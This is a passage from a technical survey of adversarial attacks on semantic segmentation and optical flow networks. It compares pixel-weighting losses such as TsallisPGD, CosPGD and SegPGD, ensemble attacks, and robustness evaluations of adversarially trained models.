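At the end of each stage, the attacker projects the best image so far onto the next, smaller ball and continues from there. After the first stage, this projection reduces a 14/255 change in a colour value to 12/255 and leaves a 5/255 change as it is. The final image always stays within the true budget.

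Croce and colleagues compared this schedule with 300 iterations at a constant budget and with three random restarts of 100 iterations each. For the same total number of iterations, the shrinking budget lowered accuracy the most in almost every case. They had borrowed the idea from an earlier attack under the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes), where the shape of the permitted region causes the difficulty. They suspect that the difficulty in segmentation comes from the thousands of pixel losses instead, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation.

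### TsallisPGD and its adjustable focus

The weights in the Jensen-Shannon and masked losses have a fixed shape. Matyasko and colleagues use a family of losses with a parameter $q$ that determines which pixels have the most influence. The Tsallis cross-entropy and its weight are

$$\ell_q(p_y)=\frac{1-p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q}, \qquad w_q(p_y)=p_y^{\,1-q}.$$

As $q$ approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For any $q$ below 1, the loss can't exceed $1/(1-q)$, and the weight falls to zero as $p_y$ does. At $q=0$ the loss is $1-p_y$, the probability the model gives to wrong classes. Summed over the image, this is the expected number of errors if the model sampled each label from its predicted probabilities. That sum is much closer to the attacker's aim than the summed cross-entropy is.

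Zhang and Sabuncu had used the same formula, with their $q$ equal to one minus the Tsallis $q$, to keep mislabelled photographs from dominating training. A mislabelled photograph is like a fooled pixel because the given label has a low probability and effort spent on it is wasted. They also had a truncated version, similar to the mask, whose gradient is zero once the probability of the given label falls to 0.5 or below.

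With two classes, the length of the Tsallis gradient is $\sqrt2\,p_y^{1-q}(1-p_y)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the probability at which it is longest:

$$p_y^\star=\frac{1-q}{2-q}.$$

The peak is at 0.5 for $q=0$ and at 0.75 for $q=-2$. Matyasko and colleagues derive this formula from a lower bound on the gradient, which they call a proxy. The formula also gives the exact peak for any number of classes if the wrong classes keep their relative shares of the remaining probability, because the length of the cross-entropy gradient is then exactly proportional to $1-p_y$.

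At $q=0$, pixel B's gradient in the running example is about half as long as pixel A's, so the attack moves in the useful direction. The table compares the summed losses in the three states described earlier.

| State | $p_y$ at A | $p_y$ at B | Cross-entropy | Jensen-Shannon | Tsallis, $q=0$ | Misclassified pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.10 | 0.63 | 1.05 | 1 |
| After following PGD's gradient | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.63 | 0.67 | 1.01 | 1 |
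| After moving the other way | 0.42 | 0.39 | 1.80 | 0.54 | 1.19 | 2 |

Only the Tsallis loss is highest where both pixels are wrong. An attacker who follows it in small steps brings both pixels to about 0.41, as does CosPGD with constant weights.

Negative values of $q$ also help with the tiny gradients of confident correct pixels, a problem CosPGD barely addresses. At $q=-2$, a correct pixel with confidence 0.55 has less than 8 times the gradient of one with confidence 0.99, compared with 35 times under CosPGD. Because the weight never exceeds 1, it narrows this gap by shrinking the uncertain pixel's gradient rather than enlarging the confident pixel's.

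This focus can make the attack undo an existing error. Suppose A starts at 0.99 and B at 0.05, and no change can make both wrong. At $q=-2$, A has almost all the influence, and the attack lowers A and raises B until both are near 0.70, where both predictions are correct. If $q$ then rises, this balance becomes unstable at about $-1.3$, and a slight difference between the pixels is enough for one of them to become misclassified.

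### The schedule for q

Matyasko and colleagues tried six values of $q$ between −3 and 1 on three hardened models, and no single value was best in every case. On two of the models, the value that lowered pixel accuracy most was 0.5 at a budget of 4/255, 0 at 8/255 and −1 at 12/255. This agrees with the conjecture that an attack with a larger budget can put less weight on pixels it has already fooled. The third model, tested at budgets of at most 1/255, doesn't follow this pattern, because its best value was lowest, at −2, for the smallest budget.

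TsallisPGD therefore raises $q$ linearly from −2 to 1 during the attack. The gradient is largest at a true-class probability of 0.75 at the start, 0.6 halfway through and 0.5 after two thirds of the iterations. With two classes, a pixel is misclassified when this probability is below 0.5, so the gradient peaks on misclassified pixels only in the last third of the attack.

The attack runs on APGD with SEA's shrinking budgets. APGD checks for progress by comparing losses between iterations, which is harder when the loss function itself changes. For example, pixel B's loss rises from 0.33 at $q=-2$ to 3.0 at $q=1$ even if the image stays the same. Anyone who re-implements the attack therefore has to decide which $q$ to use when comparing two iterations.

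### The weightings compared

The next table gives each attack's weight on a pixel's cross-entropy gradient in the two-class case, scaled so that a pixel with $p_y=1$ has a weight of 1 in every attack that includes it. CosPGD's cosine is held constant. The weights for class-balanced masked cross-entropy are those of the masked loss divided by the class size.

| Attack or loss | Weight | 0.90 (A) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 (B) | B's pull relative to A's | Longest gradient at |
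|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.5 | 0 |
| SegPGD, iteration 11 of 20 | 1 if correct, 1/3 if wrong | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.2 | just above 0.5 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $p_y\log_2(1+1/p_y)$ | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.32 |
| Tsallis, $q=0$ | $p_y$ | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| CosPGD | $p_y/\sqrt{p_y^2+(1-p_y)^2}$ | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
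| Tsallis, $q=-2$ | $p_y^3$ | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.75 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | just above 0.5 |
| Cut-off at 75% confidence | 0 if wrong with at least 75%, otherwise 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | just above 0.25 |

CosPGD and the Tsallis loss at $q=0$ are nearly the same attack in the two-class case, although CosPGD came from a geometric idea and the Tsallis loss from a family of entropies. They differ more when there are many classes, because only CosPGD's weight depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong classes.

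The 75% cut-off comes from *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, which also proposes a second weight that favours uncertain pixels. This weight is $e^{E}$, where $E$ is the entropy of the prediction, so with $K$ classes it ranges from 1 for a certain prediction to $K$ for a uniform one. The reasoning is that a small perturbation budget is most effective on pixels close to a decision boundary, whereas TsallisPGD starts with the opposite assumption.

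In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also start with the easy pixels, which the model labels correctly but with a confidence below 0.8. At iteration $t$ they raise this threshold to $1-0.2\,e^{-0.8t}$, so that the attack spreads from weak pixels to their more stable neighbours. They weight foreground pixels by 0.7 and background pixels by 0.3. The threshold reaches 0.96 at the second iteration and exceeds 0.99 at the fourth, so for most of its run the attack is masked cross-entropy with extra weight on the foreground. To justify the selection, Song and colleagues report that attacking only pixels with a confidence of 1 has little effect. But cross-entropy has almost no gradient at such pixels, so the loss, rather than the pixels' stability, may explain the result.

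## Which segmentation attack is strongest, and under what conditions

Published results differ on whether SegPGD or CosPGD is stronger. Agnihotri and colleagues found CosPGD much stronger on undefended models. On PSPNet, 100 iterations of SegPGD reduced mIoU to 0.83%, while CosPGD reduced it to 0.0002%. Croce and colleagues found SegPGD stronger when they ran both attacks for 300 iterations on six models, at three perturbation budgets each. SegPGD left the lower pixel accuracy in all 18 cases and the lower mIoU in 17, with one tie. Their own ensemble attack, SEA, was stronger than both in almost every case.

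The table gives their results (pixel accuracy / mIoU, in per cent) for a UPerNet that they adversarially trained on Pascal VOC. On clean images, this model has 92.7% accuracy and about 75% mIoU.

| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 89.0 / 65.6 | 77.8 / 47.3 | 56.6 / 26.4 |
| SegPGD | 88.7 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 41.4 | 45.3 / 15.8 |
| Jensen-Shannon loss | 88.7 / 64.9 | 73.9 / 41.3 | 38.6 / 15.1 |
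| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 40.6 | 31.5 / 10.3 |
| Class-balanced masked cross-entropy | 90.4 / 67.4 | 77.4 / 38.4 | 36.9 / 6.7 |
| SEA | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 5.5 |

The rows differ in more than the loss. Croce and colleagues ran CosPGD and SegPGD with plain PGD and a fixed step size chosen by a small search, but ran their own three losses with APGD and the shrinking budget. Their CosPGD also used a sigmoid to turn logits into weights, whereas the conference version of the CosPGD paper specifies softmax. They based their implementation on the paper and on correspondence with its authors.

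### The sigmoid explains most of the gap

Agnihotri and colleagues ran both attacks on the released UPerNet with APGD and tried CosPGD with each function. Matyasko and colleagues tested what appears to be the same model in 2026, also with APGD. The next table compares the mIoU after 300 iterations. The first row shows the results of Croce and colleagues, and the last row shows those of Matyasko and colleagues.

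| Set-up | CosPGD, 8/255 | SegPGD, 8/255 | CosPGD, 12/255 | SegPGD, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD, sigmoid | 47.3 | 41.4 | 26.4 | 15.8 |
| APGD, sigmoid | 44.1 | 38.7 | 21.1 | 11.3 |
| APGD, softmax | 39.5 | 38.7 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| APGD, 2026 test | 40.1 | 39.1 | 12.6 | 11.6 |

The better optimizer improves both attacks by similar amounts, so SegPGD's lead at 8/255 falls only from 5.9 to 5.4 points. Then replacing the sigmoid with softmax cuts the lead to 0.8 points. At 12/255, the same two changes reduce it from 10.6 to 9.8 and then to 1.4 points.

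The sigmoid may do so badly because it gives correctly classified and misclassified pixels similar weights. Softmax depends only on the differences between a pixel's logits, but a sigmoid converts each logit to a number between 0 and 1 separately, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5. With 21 classes, a correctly classified pixel with a logit of 8 for the true class and 0 for all others gets a CosPGD weight of 1.00 with softmax and 0.41 with the sigmoid. A misclassified pixel with a logit of 2 for the true class, 8 for one wrong class and 0 for the rest gets 0.0025 with softmax and 0.34 with the sigmoid. With the sigmoid, the misclassified pixel thus keeps 84% of the correct pixel's weight, close to the equal weighting of plain PGD.

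The tests of Matyasko and colleagues fit this. Unweighted cross-entropy left the UPerNet with an mIoU of 45.8% at 8/255 and 23.2% at 12/255, only about two points above CosPGD with a sigmoid. The CosPGD variant that Croce and colleagues showed to be weak had therefore lost most of its weighting.

### Iterations, budgets and defences

With softmax and APGD, whether CosPGD or SegPGD is stronger depends on how long they run. The table gives CosPGD's lead in mIoU points on the hardened UPerNet, computed from the scores of Agnihotri and colleagues. Negative numbers mean SegPGD was stronger.

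| Iterations | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 1.62 | 1.57 |
| 50 | −0.09 | −0.31 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 100 | −0.11 | −0.52 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| 300 | −0.25 | −0.83 | −1.39 | 0.46 |

CosPGD is stronger in short attacks, but SegPGD overtakes it after more iterations, and needs more of them as the perturbation budget grows. At 16/255, SegPGD had not overtaken CosPGD by 300 iterations. Many of these gaps are too small to mean much. When Croce and colleagues repeated their own attacks on the UPerNet with three random seeds, the scores had standard deviations of up to 0.4 points. The attacks differ more clearly in pixel accuracy at the largest budget, where 30 iterations of CosPGD reduced accuracy to 18.3% and 30 iterations of SegPGD reduced it to 28.3%.

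On undefended models, CosPGD remains stronger than SegPGD in long attacks. After 100 iterations, a UNet's mIoU was 1.55% under SegPGD and 0.01% under CosPGD. Agnihotri and colleagues also attacked DeepLabV3 with an $\ell_2$ budget of about 128/255, and the gap widened with more iterations. After three iterations the mIoU was 37.5% under SegPGD and 36.2% under CosPGD, and after 100 it was 14.8% and 11.0%.

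Matyasko and colleagues, who developed neither attack, found the same split. They tested both attacks on four PSPNets at three perturbation budgets each. Two of the models were undefended, and two were trained with DDC-AT, a form of adversarial training that gives little protection. CosPGD left the lower mIoU in all 12 cases. On three well-hardened models, SegPGD left the lower mIoU in six of nine cases and CosPGD in two, with one tie. The hardened models also had newer architectures and faced larger budgets, so the defence may not be the only cause of the difference.

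Ranking attacks also requires testing them on the same weights, not just the same architecture. Plain PGD left Gu and colleagues' DeepLabV3 at 2.85% and Agnihotri and colleagues' at 7.01%, although their PSPNet results are nearly the same.

Short attacks can also rank models wrongly. In the scores Agnihotri and colleagues report, PSPNet has an mIoU of 7.03% and DeepLabV3 4.44% after three iterations of CosPGD, although DeepLabV3 is the more robust model. CosPGD ranks the two models correctly only at ten iterations, later than SegPGD. They nevertheless write that CosPGD identifies DeepLabV3 as more robust after only three iterations, while SegPGD needs five.

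### Six attacks under one protocol

Matyasko and colleagues ran the fairest comparison of single attacks so far. They tested six losses with the same optimizer (APGD), 300 iterations, one random start and SEA's shrinking budgets. The tests covered seven models on Cityscapes, Pascal VOC and ADE20K at three budgets each, for a total of 21 settings. TsallisPGD used the same schedule in all of them. They ranked the attacks from 1 (strongest) to 6 in each setting, then averaged the ranks.

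| Attack | Average rank, accuracy | Average rank, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 |
| Jensen-Shannon loss | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 |
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 |

Ranks don't show how far apart the attacks are, so the next table lists the mIoU for five of the settings. Segmenter is a segmentation network built on a vision transformer.

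| Setting | Cross-entropy | SegPGD | CosPGD | Jensen-Shannon | Masked | TsallisPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended PSPNet, Cityscapes, 0.25/255 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| DDC-AT PSPNet, Cityscapes, 1/255 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Hardened UPerNet, VOC, 8/255 | 45.8 | 39.1 | 40.1 | 41.5 | 40.4 | 39.0 |
| Hardened UPerNet, VOC, 12/255 | 23.2 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
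| Hardened Segmenter, ADE20K, 8/255 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 7.6 |

Replacing plain cross-entropy matters much more than which of the other five replaces it. TsallisPGD was best or tied for best in 16 of the 21 settings for accuracy and 13 for mIoU. It never led the best competitor by more than 0.8 points in accuracy or 0.4 in mIoU, which is about the size of the variation between random seeds. Where another attack beat it, the largest gap was 1.4 points of accuracy, on the DDC-AT model for Cityscapes at 1/255. The case for TsallisPGD is that it is seldom far from the best, whereas masked cross-entropy, its closest competitor in accuracy, does poorly at small budgets on hardened models.

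Under the equal protocol, the losses of Croce and colleagues also compare less favorably with SegPGD. In their own tests on the UPerNet at 12/255, masked cross-entropy left an mIoU 5.5 points lower than SegPGD did. With APGD for both, the difference is 1.5 points, so most of the loss's apparent advantage came from the optimizer. The Jensen-Shannon loss now ranks slightly behind SegPGD on mIoU.

Matyasko and colleagues left out the class-balanced masked loss, which is designed to lower mIoU. Croce and colleagues had already run it on the three hardened models with the same optimizer, number of iterations and budgets. It reduced mIoU further than TsallisPGD in seven of the nine settings. On the UPerNet at 12/255, for example, it reduced mIoU to 6.7%, compared with 9.7% for TsallisPGD. The scores come from two papers, but the attacks they share give nearly the same results (10.3% and 10.1% for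 masked cross-entropy in this setting), so the comparison is reasonable. For testing mIoU with a single run, the class-balanced loss is probably the better choice, except at budgets small enough to leave most of the model's mIoU intact.

### Why ensembles beat every single attack

SEA reduced the UPerNet's mIoU to 34.6% at 8/255, while the best single attack reduced it to 38.4%. The comparison isn't quite even, because SEA runs three losses for 300 iterations each. But extra iterations alone would not close the gap, since the scores fell by only about 0.1 points when Croce and colleagues raised the count from 300 to 500 for every loss.

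The gain comes from choosing the best perturbation for each image. The Jensen-Shannon loss alone left 41.3% and masked cross-entropy alone left 40.6%, but taking the better of the two for each image left 35.2%, so the two losses fail on different images. Matyasko and colleagues found the same when they combined runs with different fixed values of $q$. On this model, the best single value left 40.0% and the combination left 36.3%. The TsallisPGD schedule, which was meant to replace the combination, left 39.0%.

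Once an ensemble of attacks is varied enough, any single attack in it makes little difference. When Agnihotri and colleagues replaced SegPGD with CosPGD in the first version of SEA, the mIoU at a perturbation bound of 4/255 went from 63.67% to 63.70%.

### Defences that failed under stronger attacks

Weak attacks made several defences look effective. The best-known case is DDC-AT, which Xu, Zhao and Jia published in 2021. It trains extra branches of the network on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Agnihotri and colleagues found that its published attack code normalised images as if their values ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, so the robustness figures in the DDC-AT paper are wrong. Agnihotri and colleagues corrected the code and attacked the PSPNet for Pascal VOC again at 8/255. After ten iterations, its mIoU was 25.4% under SegPGD and 23.0% under CosPGD.

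Even these corrected scores are far too high. With 300 iterations of SegPGD, Matyasko and colleagues reduced the DDC-AT PSPNet to 12.5% at a budget of 0.5/255. Every perturbation within 0.5/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the ten-step attack missed much more damaging inputs within its budget. Ten steps of 0.01 are probably too few and too coarse. Croce and colleagues reached 0.1% with SEA at 2/255, and at 8/255 they found no correctly classified pixels.

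Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, suspected that the problem was general because robust segmentation models seemed to lose almost no accuracy on clean images, while adversarially trained classifiers usually lose some. They attacked 22 adversarially trained models with ten attacks at 8/255 and kept the most successful result for each image. The ten include the four attacks from the first SEA, the DAG attack with two step sizes, and two of their own attacks that use the Adam optimizer. The table shows their results for PSPNet on Pascal VOC, in per cent.

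| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | mIoU, clean | mIoU, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 91.85 | 0.00 | 68.87 | 0.00 |
| DDC-AT, half attacked | 91.42 | 0.00 | 67.53 | 0.00 |
| PGD, half attacked | 91.23 | 0.51 | 66.73 | 0.06 |
| SegPGD, half attacked | 88.19 | 0.19 | 51.59 | 0.02 |
| PGD, all attacked | 79.26 | 39.25 | 24.31 | 5.37 |
| SegPGD, all attacked | 79.12 | 46.15 | 23.27 | 5.88 |

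Models trained on half clean and half attacked images had almost no robustness. The same was true of DeepLabV3 and of both networks on Cityscapes. Training only on attacked images preserved some accuracy under attack but greatly reduced mIoU on clean images.

This counts against SegPGD as a training method. Gu and colleagues also used half-clean batches, and their best PSPNet on VOC still had an mIoU of 17.0% under a 100-iteration SegPGD attack. They did not release its weights, so Halmosi and colleagues trained their own with the published code. Their copy is an imperfect substitute, with a clean mIoU of 53.8% even when they leave out background pixels, compared with the 74.5% that Gu and colleagues reported. Still, every half-clean model in the study failed, including those whose original weights were available.

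Agnihotri and colleagues trained models against CosPGD, again attacking half of each batch. After 100 iterations of CosPGD, a UNet trained this way had an mIoU of 30.6%, compared with 7.3% after SegPGD training and 6.3% after PGD training. With DeepLabV3, all three kinds of training gave about 13%. Halmosi and colleagues did not test any CosPGD-trained models. Given what happened to the other models trained on half-clean batches, the UNet's 30.6% needs to be tested with an ensemble of attacks before anyone relies on it. The three attacks that Agnihotri and colleagues ran on it gave results within 0.1 points of each other, but they share an optimizer and step size, so they could all have stalled in the same place.

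### Which models kept some robustness

Croce and colleagues trained only on attacked images. A segmentation network usually starts with a backbone from an ordinary image classifier, but their method, PIR-AT, starts with one from a classifier that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. The table gives the mIoU of UPerNets on Pascal VOC, on clean images and under SEA.

| Backbone | Attack steps in training | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
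|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 |

With two attack steps and 50 epochs, training produces a defence only if it starts from the robust backbone. With five steps, an ordinary backbone reaches the same robustness if training lasts six times as long. The robust backbone therefore mainly saves computation, at least on this dataset. A hardened PSPNet did less well, keeping 11.2% at 8/255. On ADE20K, the UPerNet fell from 31.7% on clean images to 4.9% under attack.

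Croce and colleagues used plain cross-entropy for the attacks during adversarial training. They also tried their new losses in training and saw no improvement, which they had expected because those losses give little weight to badly misclassified pixels. So the best attack for testing a model is not necessarily the best one for training it.

Halmosi and colleagues also attacked two of the PIR-AT models. These had the highest pixel accuracy under attack in the study, but they did much worse on an mIoU computed for each image separately and then averaged. In the usual pooled mIoU, large objects dominate each class. Suppose one image has a boat of 9,000 pixels, another has a boat of 100 pixels, and an attack erases only the small one. The pooled IoU for boats is still 98.9%, while the per-image average is 50%. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that the models still segment large objects under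 attack but lose small ones, and that none of the best-known models is significantly robust.

Background pixels inflate the scores in a similar way. The PSPNet trained entirely on SegPGD images classified 46.15% of all pixels correctly under attack. When Halmosi and colleagues excluded background pixels, its accuracy was only 38.46% before the attack and 9.06% under it. Much of that model's apparent robustness came from its tendency to label pixels as background.

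The two groups' findings on PIR-AT are largely compatible. A UPerNet that still classifies over 70% of its pixels correctly at 8/255 is clearly more robust than an undefended model, which gets nearly all of them wrong at 1/255. Whether that is robust enough depends on the use. A street-scene model that still finds the road but misses distant pedestrians would be a poor choice for a car.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

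All the attacks ranked above have a fixed budget and do as much damage as they can within it. A different kind fixes the damage and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes it:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_\infty \quad\text{subject to at least 99\% of the pixels being wrong.}$$

Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed published such an attack, ALMA prox, in 2023. One run gives a perturbation size for each image, which is enough to calculate the share of images that need more than $\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon$. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each budget. But the 99% rule is strict, so an attack that makes 98% of an image's pixels wrong counts as a failure even though the segmentation is useless.

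Croce and colleagues compared the two kinds by this rule on 160 images from Pascal VOC. On an undefended UPerNet, ALMA prox did about as well as SEA and as APGD with masked cross-entropy. On the hardened UPerNet, it fell far behind. At 32/255, ALMA prox failed on 77% of the images after 500 iterations, while APGD succeeded on all of them after 300. ALMA prox, at least with its default settings, therefore greatly overestimates the perturbation a hardened model can withstand.

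ALMA prox can still be useful in an ensemble. Halmosi and colleagues included it and a related attack among their ten attacks, and scaled down any perturbation that exceeded 8/255. They report that no attack dominated the others and that different models were vulnerable to different attacks.

An unequal comparison can make this kind of attack look ineffective. Agnihotri and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which penalises the size of the perturbation instead of limiting it, on an undefended DeepLabV3. After 100 iterations the mIoU was 71.8%, compared with 19.8% for PGD under an $\ell_2$ budget of about 128/255. They used a single value, 1, for the weight that balances damage against perturbation size, and the attack may have produced perturbations much smaller than the other attacks' budget.

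### Transfer between segmentation models

Early work found that perturbations computed on one segmentation model did little harm to another. Agnihotri and colleagues found almost the opposite for PSPNet and DeepLabV3, which in their tests both had ResNet-50 encoders and were trained on the same data. They computed each perturbation on one model, using 20 iterations at 8/255, and applied it to the other. The table compares the resulting mIoU with that of a direct white-box attack.

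| Attack | DeepLabV3, direct | DeepLabV3, transferred | PSPNet, direct | PSPNet, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.84 | 5.11 | 4.48 | 4.58 |
| SegPGD | 3.31 | 1.93 | 1.82 | 1.77 |
| CosPGD | 0.12 | 1.67 | 0.04 | 1.21 |

On DeepLabV3, PGD and SegPGD did more damage with perturbations computed on PSPNet than with perturbations computed on DeepLabV3. An attacker who knows DeepLabV3's weights could also use the PSPNet perturbations, so the direct attacks had failed to find the strongest perturbations available. Only CosPGD showed the expected advantage from direct access. This independently supports the view that PGD's plateau on DeepLabV3 comes from the attack and not from the model.

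Transferred attacks are much weaker against a hardened model. Croce and colleagues attacked a PIR-AT Segmenter on ADE20K, where its clean mIoU is 28.7%. At 12/255, perturbations from an undefended Segmenter reduced its mIoU to 27.8%, and perturbations from a Segmenter with ordinary adversarial training reduced it to 19.9%. SEA, with direct access to the target model, reduced it to 1.1%.

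## Attacking outputs that are numbers rather than classes

One can judge an attack on a segmentation model by counting the pixels whose label has changed. Optical flow and restoration models output displacements or colour values instead of labels, and these can only be more or less wrong. If the true motion at a pixel is (10, 0) and the model predicts (10.2, 0), the prediction is off by 0.2 pixels, but no attack has succeeded there. The attacker must either measure how far the outputs have moved or choose an error threshold beyond which an output counts as wrong, such as the 3 pixels in F1-all.

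This also changes what makes an attack strong. An attack on a classifier is often considered stronger if it needs a smaller perturbation to change the label. In *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022) argue that this definition doesn't suit optical flow, because it is unclear whether a network can produce a given flow field at all. They instead call an attack strong if it finds the most destructive perturbation within a fixed bound. How destructive a perturbation is depends on what the attacker compares the output with.

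### Three references

The reference can be the ground truth, the model's prediction on the clean input, or a target the attacker chooses. Suppose the true motion at a pixel is (10, 0), the model predicts (7, 0) without an attack, and the target is zero motion. The table gives the distance in pixels from each reference.

| Prediction | From ground truth | From clean prediction | From target |
|---|---|---|---|
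| (7, 0), no attack | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| (13, 0) | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| (10, 0) | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| (4, 0) | 6 | 3 | 4 |

The perturbation in the second row moves the output by 6 pixels but leaves the error against the ground truth unchanged. The perturbation in the third row makes the prediction perfect. By the triangle inequality, the error cannot rise by more than the prediction moves, so the rise in error can understate a model's instability but not overstate it.

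The ground truth is the natural reference for measuring how wrong an attack makes the output. *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration* (Agnihotri, Gandikota et al., 2023) uses it to attack deblurring models, where the reference is the sharp image. Using the ground truth requires labelled data and mixes accuracy with robustness. If an attack raises one optical flow model's EPE from 1 to 5 pixels and another's from 5 to 6, the first model still has the lower error under attack, even though its output has moved by at least 4 pixels on average and the second's may have moved by only 1.

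Schmalfuss and colleagues reject the ground truth for this reason, and also because a changed pair of frames has a different, unknown ground truth. The second reason is weaker for small budgets, because changing colours by 8/255 doesn't change how the objects in a scene move, and the threat model assumes that the correct answer stays the same. It is stronger for visible patches, which cover part of the scene and have their own motion.

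Schmalfuss and colleagues measure robustness as the average distance between the attacked and the clean prediction. This needs no labels, so it works on any video. But a model that predicts zero motion everywhere would get a perfect score, so the measure is useful only alongside an accuracy score. They recommend reporting the two separately because they think accuracy and robustness probably hinder each other. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) uses the clean prediction only where no ground truth exists. Its scores on data with and without ground truth therefore measure different things and can't be averaged sensibly.

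Schmalfuss and colleagues define attack strength as the average distance between the attacked prediction and a chosen target, so a lower value means a stronger attack. This measure compares two attacks fairly if they share a target, norm and budget. It can mislead across scenes, because the starting distance varies. With a target of zero motion, an attack that reduces the average motion from 5 pixels to 4 scores as stronger than one that reduces it from 50 to 30, even though it reduces the motion much less.

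A failed targeted attack is also weak evidence that attacks with other targets would fail. An attacker can try every class as the target against a classifier and keep the most damaging result, but can't try every flow field because there are infinitely many.

### Why an attack on the clean prediction needs a random start

With the clean prediction as reference, an untargeted attack begins at the point where the error is zero. Write $f(x)$ for the clean output and use the squared error as the loss:

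$$L(\delta)=\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2, \qquad \nabla_\delta L = 2\,J^{\top}\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big).$$

The matrix $J$, the Jacobian at $x+\delta$, describes how strongly each output depends on each input value. At $\delta=0$ the bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero however sensitive the network is. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged, because the sign of zero is zero. So does an iterated attack that starts from the clean image, such as BIM, because it computes the same zero gradient at every iteration.

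The end-point error doesn't avoid the problem, because its derivative is undefined where two vectors coincide. The software then returns either zero or an invalid number, depending on how the loss is implemented. Schmalfuss and colleagues note the same flaw for targeted attacks, but it rarely caused them trouble because a small perturbation budget keeps the prediction from matching the target exactly. When the clean prediction is the reference, however, every pixel matches exactly at the start of the attack, so the derivative is undefined everywhere.

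A random start solves this. After a small random perturbation $\eta$, the output has moved by about $J\eta$, and the gradient is about $2J^{\top}J\eta$. Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs. The first output changes 10 times as much as the first input, and the second output changes as much as the second input. If the random start moves both inputs by 0.01, the gradient is (2, 0.02), so an $\ell_2$ step changes almost only the first input, to which the output is more sensitive. Repeated steps resemble power iteration, a method for finding the direction that a matrix stretches most.

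The first step still depends on the random draw. A single-step attack can't correct a poor start, so FGSM needs several restarts here more than PGD does.

An attack against the ground truth avoids this problem unless the model's output matches the ground truth exactly. Restormer, a transformer-based restoration network, scores 31.99 dB on clean test images in the deblurring experiments. This corresponds to a typical error of 0.025 per colour value, which is enough to give FGSM a direction. Segmentation attacks that use the model's own labels as the reference also avoid the problem, because the predicted class never has a probability of exactly 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy is therefore not zero.

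### How the loss distributes effort among pixels

Here $e_i$ is the difference between the output and the reference at pixel $i$. The length of the loss gradient with respect to that output determines how much the pixel influences the attack, before accounting for the network's own sensitivity. The last two columns compare a flow pixel with an error of 0.5 pixels and one with an error of 20 pixels.

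| Loss at a pixel | Formula | Gradient length | Error 0.5 | Error 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | $\|e_i\|_2^2$ | $2\|e_i\|_2$ | 1 | 40 |
| End-point | $\|e_i\|_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute, both components wrong | $\lvert e_{i,u}\rvert+\lvert e_{i,v}\rvert$ | $\sqrt2$ | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Under the squared loss, the pixels with the largest errors dominate, and their influence has no upper limit. This imbalance is more severe than with cross-entropy, where a pixel's gradient with respect to its logits never exceeds 1.41. If the reference is the ground truth, the attack also starts by concentrating on the pixels the model already predicts worst. The end-point and absolute losses give nearly every pixel the same influence, regardless of its error.

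The score determines whether the imbalance does any harm. Suppose the true motion is 20 pixels long at both pixel A and pixel B, and the error is 2.5 pixels at A and 20 at B. Suppose also that every available change raises one error by as much as it lowers the other.

| State | Error at A | Error at B | Average EPE | Summed squared error | Wrong under F1-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.5 | 20 | 11.25 | 406 | 1 |
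| Move towards larger error at B | 0.5 | 22 | 11.25 | 484 | 1 |
| Move towards larger error at A | 4.5 | 18 | 11.25 | 344 | 2 |

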